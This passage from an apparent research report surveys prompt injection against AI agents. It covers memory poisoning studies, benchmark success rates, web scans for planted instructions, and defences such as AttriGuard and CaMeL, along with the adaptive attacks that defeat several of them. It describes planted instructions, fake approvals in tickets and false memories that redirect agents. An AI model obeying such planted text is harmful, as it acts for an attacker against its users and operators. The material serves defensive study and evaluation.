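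In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text through this process. They joined AgentDojo tasks into 93 series of 3 to 35 tasks and gave the agent a fresh context for each task. They added one malicious instruction to a tool result in the first task, and the agent then continued with ordinary work. They repeated this with five memory systems and GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. For the last column, they first used another model to adapt the planted text to each memory system.

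| Memory system | Series in which the text was stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks with the attacker's action | Series with the action in any later task | The same, adapted text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
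| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

Four of the systems stored some version of the text almost every time, so most of the variation comes from what happened after storage. Graphiti, for example, retrieves facts about how things are related. In one banking series, it stored the malicious instruction exactly, but the facts it returned did not include it.

An agent that ignores an injection at first may still act on it later. With A-MEM as its memory, the agent carried out the attacker's aim during the first task in 25.3 per cent of task series, and during at least one later task in 45.7 per cent. The injected text stays in memory, so it can influence the agent again with each request. A security test that stops after the task in which the agent reads the injection would miss these later effects.

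The planted text can also multiply, because if the agent retrieves the instruction and obeys it, the harness may save a record of that action as a new memory. About 40 per cent of A-MEM's retrievals of planted text in later tasks included material from these newer entries, with or without the original. Deleting the original entry would leave the copies in place.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied documents designed to make an assistant save a false memory about its user, such as a preference for uploading files to a certain address. GPT-5.5 saved the false memories in up to 99.8 per cent of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 false memories aimed at tool use or other actions. Once an assistant had retrieved such a memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89 per cent of tests, depending on the model. When the later request was close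 to the attacker's goal, up to 66 per cent of the attacks aimed at actions succeeded at all three steps of saving, retrieving and acting on the memory.

Jiang and colleagues also found that an agent that resists injections during a run may still be vulnerable to poisoned memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every task injection but gave way in 38.8 per cent of their memory-poisoning cases. In those cases, the stored text supplied false preferences or excuses for a request that the agent would normally refuse. Because this differs from the task-injection test, the figure doesn't show that the model obeyed the same instructions once they were in memory.

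Some of the highest published success rates depend on favourable conditions. *MemPoison* (2026) reports rates of up to 95 per cent for planted text that has no effect until a later query contains a trigger, but its attacker enters the text as a user. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) re-examines an earlier attack that was also carried out through user queries. That attack was claimed to get text into memory over 95 per cent of the time and to produce the final action over 70 per cent of the time on most datasets, but the paper notes that the original tests mostly used idealised or controlled settings.

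An empty memory is one such condition, because the harness then has few entries besides the planted text to choose from when it looks for relevant ones. Yang and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks came from several domains. The attacker's action appeared in none of the later tasks with Letta and in 5.3 per cent with Memora, the highest rate of any system. With Memora, the action still occurred at least once in 45.2 per cent of the series.

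## How often do injections succeed against current agents?

Reported success rates run from zero to more than 90 per cent. Many of them come from small or older models, and the researchers counted different things. To interpret a rate for a current agent, a reader needs to know what counted as a success, how many attempts the attacker had and whether the agent ran with the developer's safeguards, meaning software outside the model, such as a classifier that checks incoming text for injections.

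### What AgentDojo counts

Several of the results above come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024 with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Lee and colleagues used a version with 949 security test cases. The agent works in a simulated office workspace, bank, travel service or Slack team. Each test case pairs a harmless request, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where a stranger's text normally would, for example in the body of an email.

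When the run ends, a program checks the state of the simulated environment, such as whether money has moved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that this avoids using a language model as the judge. But such a check detects only completed actions. Suppose a ticket led the operations assistant to the attacker's page, but the assistant asked the engineer before restarting anything. A check for a restart would record a failed attack, even though the attacker had changed the assistant's behaviour.

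AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, to test whether it can achieve them. Without that comparison, a weak agent could look secure only because it could not do what the attacker wanted.

Early scores are now only of historical interest. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases. GPT-4 followed the injected instructions 24 per cent of the time, and nearly twice as often when extra wording reinforced them.

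### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

AgentDojo's first attacks were relatively simple, as its creators acknowledged. They were also static, meaning that the tester writes the text in advance and doesn't change it in response to the agent. An adaptive attack is revised according to how its target responds. SecurityWeek describes one method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which a program tries candidate injections on the target model, discards those that fail and develops the promising ones further. Google DeepMind found that in an email scenario this attack succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5. Both models are now old, but few static tests of that period gave rates as high.

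Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues that testing a system with weak attacks reveals little about how susceptible it is. A static test can also become too easy as models improve. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them.

Many of the current figures come from tests that fall between the two types. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people attack AI models for prizes. Dziemian (2026) reports on one contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing. They succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models tested. Gray Swan then selects attacks from its contests and runs them against newer models.

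The contestants could revise their attacks as they went, but a newer model receives the final text unchanged. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks from Gray Swan's contests also work on other models. Reused attacks are therefore a serious test, though probably an easier one than new attacks by people who can study the model.

### The latest figures

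OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one test by the company and one by Gray Swan. In OpenAI's test, an automated attacker called GPT-Red plants instructions in third-party content. These attacks succeeded 0.21 per cent of the time against Astra and 3.77 per cent of the time against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained Astra against this kind of attacker, using the GPT-Red approach. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5 per cent of cases, with safeguards on and 15 attempts per scenario.

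Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded in 0.2 per cent of cases with one attempt and 2.0 per cent with 15. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in the 129 scenarios Anthropic used to test Opus 5 as a browser agent.

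The best independent source for Google's Gemini 4 models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that opened in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest injection success rate, at 2.3 per cent within 15 attacks. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 2.5 per cent, and those of Anthropic's models were slightly higher. Injections succeeded in 94.3 per cent of cases against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

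| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | 1 | Not specified | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, earlier set | 1 | Not specified | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, earlier set | 15 | Not specified | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
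| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser scenarios | Not specified | Not specified | 0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | Not specified | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | Not specified | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The rates with 15 attempts are the percentage of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, while the rates with one attempt are the percentage of all attempts that succeeded.

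Models with similar names can perform very differently. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol had a failure rate of 2.87 per cent on OpenAI's test, about 14 times Astra's. A company that switches from Astra to Sol can't assume that Astra's score still applies.

### Which figures can be compared?

Figures for different models are comparable when they come from the same version of the same test, with the same number of attempts and the same safeguards. On the attacks Anthropic used for Opus 5, the probability that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Opus 5 resisted those attacks better than the other three.

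Opus 5's 2.0 per cent and Astra's 8.5 per cent can't be compared directly because the attacks were different. TechFeed, summarising the Opus 5 results, counts 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, while OpenAI refers to 1,810 attacks in its card. The two companies also report different results for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports 27.0 per cent within 15 attempts, and Anthropic reports 20.0 per cent. Opus 5 might well have scored worse on the larger set, but one result can't be reliably converted into the other.

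The tracker's figures aren't comparable with either company's. Gray Swan had moved to version 2.0 of its injection benchmark by the time it published the tracker. Opus 5's 2.0 per cent looks slightly better than Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3 per cent, but the tracker ranks Google's models ahead of Anthropic's.

The setting can affect success rates even more than the choice of attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.5 per cent of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. In Anthropic's browser tests, VentureBeat reports, 31.5 per cent of attempts against the same model succeeded without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. Those figures are for the model with thinking on, meaning it reasons at length before it acts. With safeguards on and thinking off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

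The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per agent. The Decoder describes a 2025 contest in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4 per cent of attempts. Every agent failed at least once, so the rate per agent was 100 per cent.

Gray Swan's later contests mix injections with other hazards. In November 2026, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3 per cent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nemotron. These aren't injection rates, because they include users' attempts to get dangerous help from the model.

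Most of these figures depend on Gray Swan, which also does private evaluations for AI developers. Gray Swan (2026) states that it pays for its public tests itself and keeps full editorial control. Nvidia helped it develop 12 of the tracker's other benchmarks, but Nvidia's model still came last on injection, which is mildly reassuring about Gray Swan's independence. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, has a rival benchmark of long business tasks called *FrontierBreach*. PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider and describes its benchmark as the only one known to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. The tracker's 2.5 per cent for Carbon contradicts the second claim, but results from both benchmarks indicate that even this model can be hijacked.

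### What happens when an attacker tries again?

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Let *p* be the success rate per attempt and *n* the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of another, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each injection attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6 per cent over 10 attempts and 63.4 per cent over 100.

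Several published results give both a single-attempt rate and a rate for repeated attempts, so the formula can be checked against them. In the table, the Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, and the other two rows come from the Opus 5 system card. In the Opus 4.6 test, the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

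| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula predicts | Test found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula always predicts too many successes, especially for long series of attempts, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. For example, 100 scenarios could have an average success rate of 1 per cent per attempt. If every scenario has that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each will succeed at least once in about 63 scenarios. If injections always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99, the average is the same, but the attacker succeeds in only one scenario however often he tries.

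An average can therefore hide a serious weakness. Opus 5's 2.0 per cent average could come from injections succeeding 56 per cent of the time in one of the 28 scenarios and never in the others. The average would then greatly understate the risk to a company whose agent does that kind of work.

Attempts also resemble each other. If a model ignores an instruction because it detects the trick, it will probably ignore the same trick reworded. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a large collection of successful attacks may be mostly one attack repeated, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. The 1,810 attacks in Gray Swan's set may therefore use far fewer distinct techniques.

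An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so his tenth attempt may be much better than his first, and his chance of success can rise faster than the formula for independent attempts predicts. A benchmark that replays a fixed set of attacks can't measure this.

Whether an attacker can repeat an attack depends on where they plant it. A customer who files 100 suspicious tickets is likely to attract attention, but someone who puts an injection on a popular web page gets a new attempt each time an agent opens it. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, 100,000 visits would produce 200 hijacked runs on average, although each user would face only a small risk.

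### How much does a score of zero show?

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent's Auto Mode, the default since mid-August 2026, uses an automatic safety check instead of asking the user to approve each command. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the agent in 72 injection scenarios with ten runs each, and the attack success rate was 0.00 per cent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built an attack specifically for Claude Code, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of runs.

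Both results can be correct. The first rests more on its 72 scenarios than on its 720 runs, because ten runs of the same scenario are not ten separate tests. If 4 per cent of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 72 would include none of them about one time in 20. The testers could also include only the kinds of attack they had thought of, and Rehberger's was new. His rate describes only that attack, not the average risk to someone using Claude Code.

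The same caution applies to the zero per cent success rate for injections against Opus 5 in the browser. This is a large improvement on Opus 4.8's 31.5 per cent if the safeguards were off, but only a small improvement on Opus 4.8's 0.5 per cent if they were on.

### Injections outside the laboratory

A benchmark measures how often an attack works once an agent has read it, but the risk to a real user also depends on how often agents encounter injections. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of injections, used a Gemini model to classify the matching pages and then checked the results by hand. Many of the matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

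Many of the genuine injections were not malicious. Some were pranks meant to change an AI assistant's tone, and others were instructions to add context to a summary or stay off the site. Businesses planted text to make assistants recommend them over competitors. Google found a small number of injections meant to steal data and several that would delete a user's files if an agent followed them, but most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

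Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many there were, so the increase could be from a small base. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings with an investigation by the security company Forcepoint. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same injection templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

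These scans count planted text but don't show whether any agent obeyed it. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login, so it contains most blogs and forums but little social media, and no private email or support tickets. The search for known phrases would also miss injections in unusual wording.

Researchers have shown that attacks can work against products in everyday use. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an injection could extract data without the user doing anything. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711, but a CVE listing doesn't establish that anyone used it to steal data.

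Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes three flaws in Google's Gemini assistants, which Google has since fixed. One let text in log entries act as an injection against Gemini Cloud Assist. The operations assistant in the database example also reads logs, so it faces the same danger. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* demonstrates an injection that led Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to run unauthorised code while they were checking software for security flaws. The agents used models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the weakness was not confined to small or outdated models.

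All three demonstrations prove that an attack was possible in a real product. Google's scan shows that people are planting injections, but not that any succeeded. Neither the demonstrations nor the scan measures how often ordinary users are harmed, and a benchmark score can't measure that either. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes the same point about OpenAI's figures, which are shares of test attacks, not the probability of a breach in production.

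### Planted text that stops an attacker's agent

Defenders can plant text too. The security company Tracebit sells canaries, which are decoy passwords and other resources that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. In July 2026, the company tested whether a canary could also stop an AI agent attacking a network (Tracebit, 2026). It added a "context bomb" to the canary, a short piece of text that sets off the refusals a model learned in training. The text doesn't have to give the agent any instructions, so this is a looser kind of injection than the others in this section.

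Tracebit scored 152 attack runs in a simulated Amazon cloud environment, some with the planted text and some without. The attacking agents ran on Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek 4 Pro, GLM 5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. SecurityBrief UK gives the results per run.

| Outcome of the attack | Without planted text | With planted text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
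| Compromised the whole environment | 36% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access | 93% | 0% |

Tracebit has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the decoys that would carry the text. It also ran few tests per model, about 15 in each condition if it divided the 152 runs evenly. A true success rate as high as 18 per cent could plausibly produce no successes in 15 runs, but a fall from 93 per cent to zero is far too large to be chance.

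The test doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker who expects it. Such an attacker could switch to a model without those refusals, or have the harness remove suspicious text before the model reads it.

Attackers already use similar text. Tracebit notes that in 2025 the security company Check Point reported malware carrying an injection aimed at any AI tool inspecting it. Another company, Socket, found strings in the wild written to make a model refuse. A customer who put such a string in a support ticket might stop the operations assistant from investigating the slow checkout page, without getting it to run any commands.

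## What stops an injected instruction from becoming a tool call?

Before the fake approval in the ticket can lead to a restart of the production database, the harness has to fetch the ticket, the model has to read it and propose the restart command, and the harness has to run the command. Developers can intervene at each of these steps: they can train the model to ignore the fake approval, remove it before the model reads the ticket, check the proposed command, or keep tickets away from the model that proposes commands. Researchers have tested most of these defences on AgentDojo. Unless stated otherwise, the attack success rates below are the share of AgentDojo test cases in which the attack succeeded, and the attacks are static.

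### Training on many attacks, or on one attack many times

Training a model to ignore embedded instructions requires examples of attacks, which developers now generate automatically. An attacking model writes injections, and the developer keeps those that work and trains the agent to finish the user's task despite them. An attacking model that succeeds more often might provide better training material.

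He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *PIPETTE* with two attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) had built PISmith to test defences, and describe it in a paper of the same name. On 560 practice tasks against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on each collection of injections, then ran three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks. One attack was static and two were adaptive, with up to about 250 attempts at each task. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with a third generator of their own. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best.

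| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct runs | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of correct runs | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

This study prompted the news that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. It compares agents trained on different collections of attacks, so it doesn't show that training made any of them worse than an untrained agent. The gap between PISmith and RL-Hammer is also uncertain, because it is 19 hijacked tasks against 11 in the top row but only one or two tasks in the other rows. Zorz adds that the team chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates overstate the average risk.

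PIPETTE's generator collected the most injections of the three and produced the most resistant agents in every row, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. He, Wang and colleagues think the older generators kept rewording one trick, such as claiming that the user's task was already complete. RL-Hammer's rewards for variety measured differences in the text, which the generator could produce by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words.

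To measure how varied the attacks were, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection worked and condensed the descriptions into a short list of techniques. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from another source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PIPETTE's generator earns an extra reward when a successful injection uses a technique missing from its list.

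Training can also make an agent too cautious. After Llama was trained to imitate correct runs on RL-Hammer's collection, it completed 15.46 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 40.21 per cent. An assistant that gives up whenever a log line looks suspicious won't act on the fake ticket, but it won't fix the slow checkout page either.

PIPETTE therefore trains the agent to make two checks before each call: whether the latest tool result tries to redirect the task, and whether the planned call serves a goal that the user authorised. It also scores each token $y_j$ that the agent writes after reading an injection:

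$$r(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid C,\,z^+,\,y_{<j})}{\pi(y_j\mid C,\,z^-,\,y_{<j})}$$

Here *C* is the context containing the injection and $y_{<j}$ is what the agent has written so far in this step. The note $z^+$ tells the model to ignore the injection, and $z^-$ tells it to obey. A positive score means the token is more likely under $z^+$, and training makes such tokens more probable. Scoring each token gives the agent more precise feedback than a single score for the whole run. Neither note is available after deployment, when nobody knows which text is malicious.

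This approach assumes that the developer can retrain the model and that future attacks will resemble the techniques in the training set.

### Removing the instruction before the model reads it

Tool-result parsing, by Yu and colleagues at Harbin Institute of Technology, relies on an agent usually needing only a small part of what a tool returns. Before the call, the model states what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. A separate request to the model then extracts only that data from the result. If the operations assistant needs an error code and a time from a ticket, the fake approval fits neither description and never reaches the agent.

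When the agent needs the whole text, for example to summarise it, a second module shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the module removes the words that triggered the call.

The method assumes that harmless text won't prompt a tool call, but a genuine maintenance page is supposed to prompt one. It also assumes that a malicious value will look wrong. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user wants to pay a doctor, and planted text gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address has the right format and the agent calls the right tool, so this attack on data flow gets through. The cleaning can also remove things the agent needs. With no attack, Qwen3-32B completed 45.36 per cent of tasks when both modules were used, compared with 83.51 per cent without them.

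Cruder filters discard any result they classify as malicious. He, Wang and colleagues tested one such filter, PromptGuard, against an attack that imitates the markers between conversation turns. It cut the attack's success rate on Qwen3-4B from 46.19 to 0.24 per cent, but the agent then completed only 16.19 per cent of the users' tasks, about half as many as without the filter.

### Would the agent have made the call anyway?

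AttriGuard, by He and colleagues at Zhejiang University and elsewhere, tests each call that the agent proposes. If the engineer's request is the reason for a call, the agent should still make it when the tool results contain the same facts but put less pressure on it to act. A call that an injection caused should disappear. The researchers call the difference the control effect:

$$CE(c)=\log P(c\mid C)-\log P(c\mid C^{0})$$

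Here *c* is the proposed call, *C* is the real context and $C^0$ is an ideal version of that context in which tool results inform the agent without steering it. Suppose the assistant would restart the database with probability 0.60 in the real context but only 0.03 in the ideal one. The control effect is then log(0.60/0.03), or about 3.0. If the second probability were 0.50, the effect would be about 0.2, which would suggest that the restart didn't depend much on pressure from the ticket.

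These probabilities are usually unavailable from commercial models, and nobody can construct a perfect $C^0$, so AttriGuard runs the agent a second time on rewritten tool results and checks whether the call reappears. To rewrite the results, a helper model turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and changes commands into reports of what the text says. In the strictest setting, it also weakens any claim that an action is necessary.

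When the assistant proposes the restart at the fifth step of the attack on the database, AttriGuard holds the command and builds a second context. It copies the engineer's request, including her rule, and the assistant's earlier actions unchanged, but rewrites the log, the ticket, the maintenance page and the list of connections. The page's order to restart immediately becomes a statement that the page recommends a restart.

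Suppose that in this second context the model requests the engineer's approval instead. AttriGuard finds no matching restart, so it blocks the original command and returns a warning to keep to the user's task. If the second run had proposed an identical restart, AttriGuard would have executed the original command. If the details of the restart had differed, another model would have judged whether the original command fitted the engineer's request.

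The test could still fail here. The model might propose a restart because of the blocked connections alone, despite the engineer's rule. AttriGuard would then let the command through, because it tests what caused a call, not whether the engineer allowed it. The second context would also still contain the false approval, because the assistant wrote at the fourth step that it would follow the approved procedure, and AttriGuard copies the assistant's earlier messages unchanged.

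Long tasks are harder for AttriGuard because every legitimate call has to pass. If it wrongly blocked 2 per cent of legitimate calls, a task with 18 such calls would have about a 30 per cent chance of having at least one blocked. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can need that many calls, Llama-3.3-70B completed roughly 20 per cent fewer tasks with the defence. The method also assumes that the user hasn't asked the agent to follow instructions in the outside text.

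*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a variant that compares several trial runs whenever a tool result arrives, varying both the user's message and the result. It combines scores from neighbouring steps, so it can detect an injection whose influence builds gradually. It then cleans the suspect result and lets the agent choose again, whereas AttriGuard only blocks the call. In AgentDojo tests on three models, no attack succeeded against AgentSentry, while the best competing defence on each model let through an average of 1.54 to 7.26 per cent of attacks. Without an attack, AgentSentry's false-alarm rate was 2 to 5 per cent.

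### Keeping outside text away from the main agent

AGENTSYS, by Wen and colleagues, keeps raw tool results out of the main agent's context. Before each call, the main agent declares which fields it wants back, such as an error code, a start time and the number of customers affected. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and fills in those fields, and AGENTSYS then discards the worker and its context. The main agent receives only the completed fields, none of which is for an approval.

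The worker can call further tools if it needs more information. When one of those calls could change something, for example by sending a message or altering a file, a validator compares it with the user's request without seeing the raw tool results. If the validator rejects the call, another model removes instruction-like passages from the text and the worker starts again.

AGENTSYS assumes that the main agent can specify in advance what it needs and that a short form is a safe channel. A free-text field weakens the second assumption. If the main agent asked for a "suggested fix", the worker could return the attacker's recommendation to restart. The final software check confirms that the form is valid JSON, a standard data format, but doesn't check whether its contents are harmless. The validator checks the workers' tool calls but not the main agent's, so it wouldn't stop the main agent from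 acting on that recommendation.

Isolation alone reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 30.66 to 2.19 per cent, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. The full system reduced the rate to 0.78 per cent without the drop in completed tasks.

### Deciding the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, the 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, goes further by fixing the sequence of tool calls in advance. A privileged model sees the user's request but no tool results, and writes a plan as a short program. For the slow checkout page, the plan might look like this:

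```python
log = read_log("checkout database")
code = extract(log, "error code")
tickets = search_tickets(code)
report = summarise(tickets)
show_engineer(report)
```

A second model, which has no tools, reads the log and tickets to carry out the `extract` and `summarise` steps. Ordinary software executes the program, which contains no restart, and no wording in a ticket can add one. CaMeL also tracks where data came from, so a policy can stop the program from sending a report to an address found in a ticket. A false statement in a ticket could still end up in the report.

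But the engineer asked for a fix, and this plan only produces a diagnosis. The privileged model can't choose a repair before anyone knows the fault. It could include several conditional repairs, but the tickets might then influence which one the program ran. CaMeL therefore suits tasks with predictable steps. IPIGuard, a looser design, lets the agent make extra calls that only read data. In He and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, IPIGuard completed 73.91 per cent of tasks and CaMeL 38.04 per cent, but 3.43 per cent of attacks succeeded against IPIGuard and none against CaMeL.

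Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, an agent without human supervision should have at most two of three capabilities: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. The operations assistant has all three. The company could split it into one agent that reads tickets and another that repairs servers, but the logs also contain text from outsiders, so the repair agent couldn't read them freely either.

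How often attacks succeed under the rule, and how much usefulness the agent loses, depend on which capability the company removes. The rule also relies on designers being able to tell trusted input from untrusted input. Permitted combinations of capabilities can still be harmful. For example, an agent without access to private data can still post an attacker's message in public.

### What does the protection cost?

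The next table shows the attack success rate and the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack, before and after each defence was added. The tests used different models and attacks, so the results can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Model | Attack success rate | User tasks completed | Measured by |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| PIPETTE training | Qwen3-4B | 33.29% → 0.48% | 61.86% → 64.95% | He, Wang and colleagues |
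| Tool-result parsing, both modules | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.45% → 0.53% | 61.86% → 48.45% | Yu and colleagues |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.89% → 0% | 57.61% → 67.39% | He and colleagues |
| AGENTSYS | GPT-4o-mini | 30.66% → 0.78% | 63.54% → 64.36% | Wen and colleagues |
| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.89% → 0% | 57.61% → 38.04% | He and colleagues |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o-mini | 30.66% → 0% | 63.54% → 29.97% | Wen and colleagues |
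| CaMeL | Qwen3-4B | 33.29% → 1.71% | 61.86% → 57.73% | He, Wang and colleagues |

In tests by three teams, the drop in task completion with CaMeL ranged from a few percentage points to more than half of the tasks otherwise completed. The teams used different models, and each was testing CaMeL as a rival to its own defence, so the choice of model and the setup may matter as much as CaMeL's design.

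A rise in completed tasks can have little to do with security. Meta-SecAlign, a model that Chen and colleagues trained with a later version of SecAlign, completed 78.26 per cent of tasks, compared with 59.78 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, the model it is based on. According to He and colleagues, much of the gain came from fewer formatting errors in its tool calls. A low attack success rate can also mislead if the agent completes few tasks. In Wen and colleagues' tests, no attack succeeded against a defence called IsolateGPT, but its agent completed only 6.25 per cent of the users' tasks.

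Some defences also make agents much slower. In tests where agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash were under attack, an undefended agent took about 11 seconds per task, compared with 32 seconds with AttriGuard and 165 seconds with CaMeL.

### Attacks written to beat the defence

The low rates in the table of costs come from static attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with strong adaptive attacks and found none withstood them. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, likewise write that many defences first reported as effective later showed limited robustness.

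He et al. adapted Nasr's method to test AttriGuard and several rivals. They told the attacking model how each defence worked and showed it which calls the defence had blocked. The attacking model had up to 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Defence | Model | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
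| PIGuard, a filter | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.92% | 52.46% |
| PromptArmor, a filter | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 29.51% |
| MELON, a test of proposed calls | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 81.97% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.56% |
| Meta-SecAlign, a trained model | Llama-3.3-70B | 1.64% | 24.59% |
| AttriGuard | Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 9.84% |

MELON reruns the agent with the user's request hidden and raises an alarm if the agent still proposes similar tool calls. It stopped every static attack in this sample, but adaptive attacks succeeded in four cases out of five. With 500 attempts, the attack success rate rose to 90.16 per cent against MELON but stayed at 6.56 per cent against AttriGuard. This is encouraging for AttriGuard, although its developers designed the test.

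All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there, and opening the page then looked like a sensible part of the user's task. In the database example, the ticket gets the assistant to open the attacker's maintenance page in much the same way.

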